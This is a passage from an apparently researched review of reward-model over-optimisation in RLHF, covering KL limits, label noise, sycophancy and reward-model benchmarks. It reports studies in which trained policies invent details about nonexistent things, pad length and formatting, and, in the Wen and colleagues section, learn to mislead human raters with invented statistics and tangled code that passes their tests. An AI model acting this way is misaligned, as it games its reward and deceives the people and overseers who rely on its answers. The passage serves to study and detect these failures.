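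### How much optimisation the data can support

A team with a fixed number of comparisons needs to know how large a KL divergence they justify. Aouad and colleagues derive a ceiling on the gain in gold reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Sigma is the standard deviation of quality among responses, and p is the share of all possible responses that count as candidate answers to any one prompt. In practice, p represents how well labels collected on some prompts carry over to others. If p is 1, every response is a candidate for every prompt, so every comparison is useful for all prompts. If p is 0.001, only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt.

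The proof sets two limits, and whichever is lower applies. One is the bell-curve limit from the previous section, under which K nats of optimisation can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, so an uncompared response has average quality in expectation. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are candidates for a given prompt. Even with the exact quality of each candidate, a policy could do no better than return the best one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution beats the average by at most σ√(2 log N) in expectation. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of returning an average response.

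No method of fitting the reward model can beat this ceiling, because the proof lets the policy use the labels directly. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset whose gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when K and p√M are both large. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a full ranking.

The value of further labels depends heavily on p:

| p | Comparisons | Most KL divergence that can help (nats) | Ceiling on the gain (standard deviations) |
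|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.94 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |

Collecting ten times as much data raises the ceiling by 11% if p is 1 and by 32% if p is 0.001. The team with narrow data therefore gains more from more labels, provided its KL budget is large enough. A team that limits the KL divergence to 2 nats has a ceiling of 2 standard deviations in all four cases, so more labels would not raise it.

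To test the law, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the resulting 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these and measured the highest gold reward each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When they added realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, the √log M curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation across the proxies tested.

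These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because each curve was fitted to only ten reward models and a curve in log M did about as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%). The paired tests did favour √log M for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The good fit down to 600 comparisons suggests that the minimum of 2,000 in *Scaling Laws* isn't universal.

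Two features of the experiment limit its use for planning. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts and was quite different from one with a single comparison on each of 600 prompts. Aouad and colleagues also used best-of-n and policy tilting instead of training a policy. Policy tilting reweights a fixed set of sampled responses by the exponential of their scores to imitate the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. With 8,192 samples, neither method can go beyond about 9 nats of KL divergence.

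A PPO run can go much further than that, and some of its KL divergence comes from changes that don't improve responses. The ceiling still applies, but the KL divergence at which it levels off is a poor stopping point for PPO. The formula also levels off without ever falling, so it shows when more optimisation can't help but not when it starts to do harm.

### A plateau in place of a fall

Quality was flat rather than falling at the end of recent reinforcement learning runs. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models built on the same two families. In economics, rent-seeking means earning income without producing anything of value, and the paper applies the term to reward that doesn't reflect quality.

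The Qwen reward model learned faster, so Wang and colleagues trained it on only 3,000 pairs, which gave both reward models a ranking accuracy of 79.8%. The gold reward was the average score from two larger, 8-billion-parameter reward models. They ran each of the four combinations of policy and reward model three times, for 600 steps of RLOO each time, with a KL penalty weight of 0.005.

Their main measure is the capture index, the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't back:

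$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

Both gains are in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index of 1 means that the gold reward has not risen at all, and a higher value means that it has fallen below its starting level.

At step 600 the index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the two Qwen policies and 0.61 and 0.66 for the two Llama policies. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end. The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so almost all of the later gain in proxy reward brought no gain in gold reward. Across the runs, the gold reward ended between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Training the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model was still worthwhile, because judge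 models from another family chose the final policy's responses over the starting policy's on 67% of prompts.

Average quality can level off while a policy's behaviour still changes a lot. Wang and colleagues asked each policy 300 factual questions, then asked it about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Correct answers | No answer given | Invented details |
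|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The first two percentages are for the real questions and the last is for the nonexistent items. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details almost every time. Those trained against the Llama reward model stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up. The two reward models had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, so accuracy did not predict this difference.

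The reward models' scores on responses from before training partly indicated what the policies would learn. The Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above admitting uncertainty, and the policies trained against it learned to invent more. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's responses. On the Llama policy's responses it scored invention 0.56 standard deviations higher, yet that policy learned to deflect. Checking which kinds of response a reward model scores highly before training is therefore useful, but the result can change once the policy starts producing new kinds of response.

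The gold reward missed these changes mainly because the prompts used to track it rarely asked about things that don't exist. When a response followed a wrong answer suggested by the user, the gold models scored it 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Neither proxy gave higher scores for agreeing with the user in this way, and the policies didn't become more likely to do it. Even a better gold measure won't reveal a failure that no prompt tests, so a team that wants to catch such failures has to include questions that test for them in its evaluation set.

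Formatting and length accounted for part of the empty gain. Stripping headings, lists and other formatting from the responses eliminated 35% of the empty gain for the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the gain, though this overlaps with the share from formatting. In the most extreme case, average response length grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

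Wang and colleagues also tested whether a policy exploits a reward model from its own family more easily. Reward models favoured their own family's responses by about 0.1 standard deviations before any optimisation, and this advantage didn't grow. At 4 nats of reinforcement learning, the capture index for same-family pairs differed from that for mixed pairs by only 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. The amount of training data mattered much more. With best-of-64, the average index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 labelled pairs to 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. A team choosing a base for its reward model should care more about how well the base learns from the labels than about whether it shares the policy's family.

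### Why the curves differ

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty, which most of the runs in *Scaling Laws* did not have. The evidence that the penalty caused it is thin. A single run with the penalty weight cut to 0.001 lost 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, while runs at 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007. A larger loss is expected with a weaker penalty, but runs at the standard weight lost anywhere from 0 to 0.10. The penalty also didn't keep the policies close to where they started, as they had moved between 112 and 261 nats by step 600.

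The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem. The reinforcement learning curve in *Scaling Laws* is nearly flat around its peak. If the KL divergence in the Qwen run grew in proportion to the number of steps, it was about 1.6 times as high at step 600 as at the peak at step 370. The formula then predicts a loss of about 3% of the gain. For a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations, that is a loss of 0.04 standard deviations, well within what Wang and colleagues measured. A penalty that slows the drift would keep a run on this flat stretch longer, which also fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty works like early stopping.

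The newer experiment also used different proxies. They had 1 to 2 billion parameters, which is near the top of the range in *Scaling Laws*, where the gold reward peaks later and falls more slowly. The best-of-n results show no sign of conflict, since Wang and colleagues saw no fall up to 256 samples, which is only about 4.5 nats.

Longer runs, or runs with much weaker reward models, would help to show whether gold reward levels off or eventually falls. Until then, a team shouldn't assume that its own will level off. Even if it does, the right time to stop is when the plateau begins, because further training costs money and raises the learned reward without improving quality.

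### What a gold model can miss

Except for the early results with human labelers, these curves all measure how far a proxy departs from another model. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in policies up to 250 nats from the starting policy, so the shape isn't just a product of synthetic rewards. But they tested only a handful of policies on one task, which is too little to check either formula.

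A gold model also makes mistakes. One prompt in *Scaling Laws* was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a confused sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the right answer.

Mistakes that the proxy shares with the gold model are the most serious problem for these experiments. The proxy is trained on the gold model's labels and often has a similar architecture and training data. If a policy finds a response that both models score too highly, the experiment counts it as an improvement. The measured gap between proxy and gold reward is then too small, and true quality peaks earlier than the curve suggests.

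The fiction experiments contain a likely example of a quality problem that the gold ratings missed. When the policy and reward model each had 4 billion parameters, the policy reached one of the study's higher gold ratings, yet 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect repetition across hundreds of them. Anyone reading a few dozen outputs side by side would notice the repetition immediately.

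The experiments also used models that are small compared with those developers deploy. Apart from the rubric study, the trained policies had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and those of Wang and colleagues wrote single responses of at most 1,024 tokens. None of the experiments shows how the curves look for a policy that takes many steps to complete a task and has many more ways to earn reward without doing the work.

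The choice of gold judge can determine which method appears better. Raychev and colleagues compared reward models that gave a verdict immediately with ones that reasoned first. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the immediate-verdict models produced higher-rated policies. They then had a different judge compare the best outputs from two of those pairings on 80 prompts. It preferred the stories from the immediate-verdict side on 42, close to an even split.

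## Does the preference data measure what is wanted?

A reward model's score can differ from what people want in two ways. The first is the modelling gap, where the score fails to predict the labels, usually because the reward model was trained on too few comparisons or because a response is unlike any in its training data. The second is the labelling gap, where the labels differ from what the labelers would choose with more time, more expertise or better access to the facts. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred summaries that were mostly copied, which is probably an example of the labelling gap.

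Experiments with a gold model measure only the modelling gap. The gold model supplies the labels, so they are correct by definition, apart from any noise the researchers add. The resulting curves show how far a team can optimise before the reward model stops predicting the labels, but not whether preference labels measure what is wanted.

What a team should spend money on depends on whether the reward model mispredicts the labelers' preferences or those preferences differ from what is wanted. More comparisons, a larger reward model or fresher responses can reduce the prediction errors. They don't correct the labelers' mistakes, which a more accurate reward model also reproduces more accurately.

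### How much labelers disagree

In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose the better of two answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers had screened 34 candidates and kept the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. Even so, one labeler's choice matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure can be explained in more than one way. If every pair has a better answer and each labeler independently picks it with the same probability, that probability must be about 0.74, so roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. But agreement would also be about 66% if labelers were unanimous on a third of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Few labels would then be mistakes, but two-thirds would be toss-ups.

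Random mistakes are the easier kind to tolerate. Suppose labelers would choose the better answer in a pair 90% of the time, and someone then flips a quarter of all labels at random. The better answer now wins 70% of the time, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but the order of the two answers stays the same. The flips do reduce precision. When two answers are close in quality, it takes about four times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical work by Im and Li suggesting that moderate noise doesn't prevent learning if the data is well structured.

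The lost precision can still matter when data is limited. Dubois and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with 13 prompted language models, flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of their labels, and trained a reward model on each version. At the lower rates, best-of-n kept improving with more samples, but at 25% it got worse beyond about 16 samples. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, note that labelers in early OpenAI projects disagreed about 25% of the time.

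The limit of 16 samples is now mostly of historical interest, but the finding that more label noise brings over-optimisation sooner still holds. The limit comes from 10,000 comparisons and a 2023 model, and the flips added to the simulated labelers' own disagreement. A single noisy label differed from the majority 43% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowdworkers. In the 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues, peak quality still rose with more data when about a third of the labels were flipped.

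Newer estimates of label noise vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness) and 48% in SHP. Because these are automatic flags rather than human corrections, a high share can mean either that the labels are bad or that the classifier can't predict good ones. A low share doesn't prove the labels are good, since a consistent preference for long answers is easy to predict and would raise few flags.

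Differences in taste explain some disagreement between people, but they can't explain why one person scores the same thing differently on different days. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores, on 100-point scales, that individual raters gave to near-identical material. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the same rater's scores for reworded versions of a request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

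These inconsistencies didn't average out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful, though part of this gap may come from the scale itself, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Choosing between two answers may also be easier than scoring one. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it leads to a better reward model.

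### When optimised answers mislead the raters

In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO on the crowdworkers' labels raised the policy's win rate against an OpenAI model from 44% to 55%, as judged by crowdworkers. The answers also became about twice as long. When asked who made Berlin, the trained policy wrote a fluent paragraph that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck a mayor. Dubois and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the policy had become more factual.

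In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The researchers trained both with PPO, then asked people to judge the outputs without knowing which came from the trained policy. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run tests. Each task used 250 questions.

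For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
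|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than they would have by guessing. The trained policy had learned to invent statistics and to argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas the original policy often contradicted itself. In programming, the trained policy wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full test suite. The original policy's attempt passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to spot.

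Checking the reward against human judgement would not have revealed a problem. The programming reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward probably caused the misleading behaviour.

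The study used small models and tight time limits, and it didn't test how much longer sessions or better tools would help, so its results can't be used to predict the error rate of a careful labelling project. They do show that a rise in approval isn't sufficient evidence that training worked, particularly if the raters are the same kind of people who labelled the data. They also show that the error rate can be much higher on optimised answers than on ordinary ones.

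### Labels that favour agreement

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied bias in preference labels. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to see which features of responses in HH-RLHF predicted labelers' choices, and found that labelers tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Cheng and colleagues later found more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets, but the differences were small.

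*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews this work and narrows the conclusion. It also analyses HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and a third dataset, Community Alignment, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied by dataset, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The labels therefore favour agreement in some cases, depending on the topic and how they were collected, but show no uniform preference for flattery.

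A small preference can have a large effect once a policy is optimised against it. Suppose labelers choose the agreeable response 55% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. The Bradley–Terry gap is then 0.20. If the reference policy agrees with the user 30% of the time, the exact solution raises this to 49% with beta at 0.25 and to 96% with beta at 0.05.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a similar process, in which comparisons lead to a biased reward and the policy then learns the bias. It describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. The policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained became no more sycophantic, so the outcome isn't inevitable, but OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o in 2025.

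### Values that come from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the pretrained language model it is built on, rather than from the labels or the labelers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that part of what the model learned in pretraining survives. They gave ten leading open reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Earlier work used this method on two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom".

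Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The original language models showed the same difference in their token probabilities before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank for about the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. When they varied the amount of data, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the difference. That amount didn't close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, and those built on Llama or Gemma. Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons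 still differed strikingly, although the method used to train them is designed to preserve more of the base model.

This is likely because few comparisons bear on such values, which leaves the base model's leaning to decide the score. If so, more labels of the same kind would add little. Held-out pairs from the same dataset would rarely reveal the problem either, which fits the earlier finding that reward models with equal accuracy can teach very different behaviour. The evidence is mostly about one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues didn't train policies against these reward models, so the effect on ordinary answers remains unmeasured.

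A team can look for this bias by training a second reward model from a different base model on the same labels and reading the responses that the two reward models score most differently. This takes much less compute than a reinforcement learning run, but it can't reveal a bias that both base models share.

### What to check before optimisation

The most direct test of the labelling gap is to have experts relabel a random sample, with no time limit and without seeing the original labels. With 400 pairs, a measured error rate of 20% is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Two experts should judge each pair separately, since a pair they disagree on may have no right answer. The direction of the errors matters as much as the rate. If the experts mostly change the preferred answer from a confident one to a more careful one, optimisation will amplify the original labels' bias towards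 confident answers, whereas errors with no pattern mainly require more data.

Having experts relabel a sample of the existing data will miss errors that appear only in optimised text. To look for these early, the team can add pairs in which one response is a best-of-n winner under the new reward model. Experts can also miss the same errors as the original labellers, and on questions of value their choice may be no more correct than anyone else's.

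Agreement rates are more useful when the team breaks them down by type of prompt. An average of 75% could combine near-total agreement on coding questions with chance-level agreement on medical advice. This check requires several labels for some pairs, a few pairs shown again to the same person, and an identifier for each labeler. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the public dataset MultiPref includes these identifiers but HelpSteer2 does not, and that using a larger model doesn't remove systematic conflicts between labelers. If the team also recorded the time and order of the labels, it could check whether a labeler's state changed during the work, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes.

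Labelers may often disagree on one type of prompt because the instructions are vague, the answers are nearly identical or their tastes differ. Repeated comparisons help to separate unstable judgements from settled ones. These checks do not detect mistakes that labelers share or consistent misreadings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a person who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be perfectly consistent.

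It is hard to tell from raw counts whether annotators prefer length and formatting for their own sake. The crowdworkers in *AlpacaFarm* preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time, but those answers may also have been better. The team can test for a length preference by having annotators compare an answer with a padded version of it. Other features can be tested with pairs that differ only in that feature, such as an answer with and without its headings. To test for sycophancy, the team can show annotators the same two answers under prompts in which the user holds opposite opinions, including some where the user is right.

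If the reward model favours a feature such as length but labelers and experts don't, the model hasn't learned the labelers' preferences well enough, and adding matched pairs that differ only in that feature to its training data should help. If the labelers favour it too and experts don't, the team needs better instructions or different labelers before it buys more labels. Matched pairs can't reveal a bias that nobody thought to test, and a test with 50 extra words is weak evidence of what happens with 500.

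The team should also compare the preference dataset with the prompts that the run will use. It can take a sample of those prompts and find the nearest ones in the dataset, by topic or by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Where a prompt has no close match, the reward model will have to extrapolate, perhaps to another language or to questions about things that don't exist. Similarity is a crude guide, however. Ghafouri and colleagues' similarity test matched seven pairs of requests in PluriHarms, and in four of those pairs the requests differed in how harmful they were. Even if the dataset covers the prompts well, it may not include the kinds of response that training will produce.

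Whether the preference data measures what is wanted depends partly on the share of on-policy pairs, in which both responses came from the policy that the run will start from. If that share is low, the labels mostly concern other models' strengths and mistakes. How a team samples from its own policy also matters, according to *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025). The Bradley–Terry loss works on preference probabilities, which barely change as the reward difference grows once one response is clearly better, but the training objective depends on the full difference. Ordinary sampling therefore gives large differences too little weight.

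To correct this, Feng and colleagues draw some pairs from two altered versions of the policy, one moved further from the reference policy and one moved closer to it. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and repeated rounds of DPO, this reduced the labelling and computation needed by more than 40%. A reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment couldn't detect a labelling gap.

A high on-policy share doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues drew every pair from their starting policy, and quality still fell when they optimised too far against a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels. The share also describes only the start of a run, because each update moves the policy further from the responses that labellers compared.

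## Do reward-model benchmarks predict the outcome of reinforcement learning?

Even when the labels are sound, a reward model may have learned them too poorly to train against. A benchmark, which is a public set of prompts with responses of known quality, can test for this with far less compute than a full training run. Scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on one can take less than ten minutes. Benchmark rankings predict best-of-n results well. For reinforcement learning, they identify very poor reward models but don't show which of the decent ones will produce the best policy.

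### How benchmarks measure accuracy

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, measures ranking accuracy on pairs, so guessing is right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model passes only if it scores the good one highest, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A reward model that ordered each good–bad pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 73% of these prompts (0.9³).

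Five of the six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth has 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It gets a higher mark if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones, so this part measures the size of the differences in score as well as the order of the answers.

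About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased queries from real chatbot use. Earlier benchmarks mostly reused prompts from the tests developers use to evaluate finished policies, which could make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model averaged 84.1% and scored 66.3% on precise instructions.

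### Why other models' responses can mislead

The responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models, and some of the bad ones come from models told to make mistakes. Deliberate mistakes seem easier to catch. When Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the factual section, reward models did worst on the version that contained only unprompted errors.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses. Two responses from one policy often share the same style and misconceptions, so telling them apart can require different abilities from telling a strong model's answer from a weak one's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy can differ between these two kinds of comparison.

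The researchers used an existing reward model as the gold reward and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on the same prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The first was trained only on pairs of responses from the policy, the last only on pairs of the dataset's original responses, which other models had written, and the other three on mixtures of the two.

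| Share of on-policy training pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The last reward model would have ranked first in a test on the dataset's responses, although it was the worst at judging the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this profile produced poor results and tended to cause reward hacking. The 75% mixture looks like a good compromise, since it lost only 0.4 points on the policy's responses and gained about 10 on the dataset's.

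### Good predictions for best-of-n, poor ones for PPO

To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts practical results, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The linear correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They also tried stronger models, but so many of the responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The relationship is therefore likely to be weaker for a team with a strong policy.

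They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO on the preference data that many of the reward models also used averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
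| Three trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts from the PPO run | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results with best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy with PPO. One of them scored 72.9 on the benchmark, and the policy trained against it scored 54.5. A reward model trained on flipped labels scored 42.0 on the benchmark, yet its policy scored 56.4.

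Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72. Excluding the worst reward model lowers it to 0.21, and excluding all three that learned from flipped labels lowers it to −0.72. Across the remaining 14, the benchmark's correlation with the best-of-16 result is still 0.66.

The negative correlation arises because the five mismatched reward models scored well on the benchmark but produced worse policies, so it doesn't mean that accuracy harms PPO. Among the nine that matched, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference, and the best policy (60.7) came from a reward model that scored just 55.6. However, these results use the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so the table wouldn't show whether quality fell sooner with the weaker reward models.

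Malik and colleagues attribute the losses with Llama Instruct to a difference in lineage, meaning a model's sequence of training stages. The losses remained when they changed the weight of the KL penalty. But Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, and the comparison includes only three such reward models, so it can't show how much a more distant relationship matters. The result also doesn't conflict with the finding by Wang, Du and colleagues that a shared model family gives the policy no extra leverage, because all 17 reward models here came from one family. A sensible precaution is to follow Malik and colleagues' advice and apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to the team's own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model.

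A different benchmark doesn't solve the problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has one part based on human votes in Chatbot Arena and another based on correct and incorrect answers to five standard tests. The paper also compared reward-model metrics with the performance of policies after training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this training used DPO on fixed pairs, so it couldn't test how well a reward model scores responses from a policy that keeps producing new kinds.

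Malik and colleagues also ran Preference Proxy Evaluations on their 17 reward models. The benchmark's two parts ranked the models much as RewardBench 2 did, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.95. Among the 14 reward models with normal labels, the correlation with PPO results works out at −0.29 for the part based on human votes and −0.72 for the part based on correct answers.

### Similar accuracy, opposite results

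Lai and colleagues found an even sharper failure with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning about two responses before choosing one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy twice with the same settings, once with Qwen3-14B as the judge and once with RRM-32B, which other researchers had trained specifically for judging. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2 split into pairs, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

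The learned reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, but the average score on those tests collapsed for the policy trained with RRM-32B.

To look for the cause, Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a bad presentation, and one response is better because it is kind. A judge that picks it for its bullet points is still counted as correct, but a policy trained against that judge can learn to add bullet points. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. On the human votes, the rates were 62.4% and 36.9%.

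Lai and colleagues therefore proposed counting a verdict as correct only when both the choice and the reasons are right. Across the policies they trained, this stricter score correlated with the final result at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The collapsed run accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the correlations across the other six policies are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. So accuracy was a fair guide among the judges that worked, and its main failure was not identifying the judge behind the collapsed run.

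Raising accuracy also did not always improve the policy. When Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to predict labels, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6. Training the judge to match the reference reasons in addition to the labels raised the policy's average to 59.7.

This evidence supports checking reasons, but it doesn't prove that bad reasons caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B is also a larger relative of the policy, which may have helped. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches, and a model's stated reasons may not have determined its verdict. An ordinary reward model gives only a score, so a team using one has to rely on the matched pairs described earlier.

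In another comparison, the largest and highest-scoring reward model did produce the best policy on the main measure. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe how a team at NVIDIA trained reward models of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 Instruct family, using a dataset of 82,000 pairs. Their scores on the original RewardBench rose with size:

| Reward model | RewardBench score |
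|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% |
| 72 billion | 95.2% |

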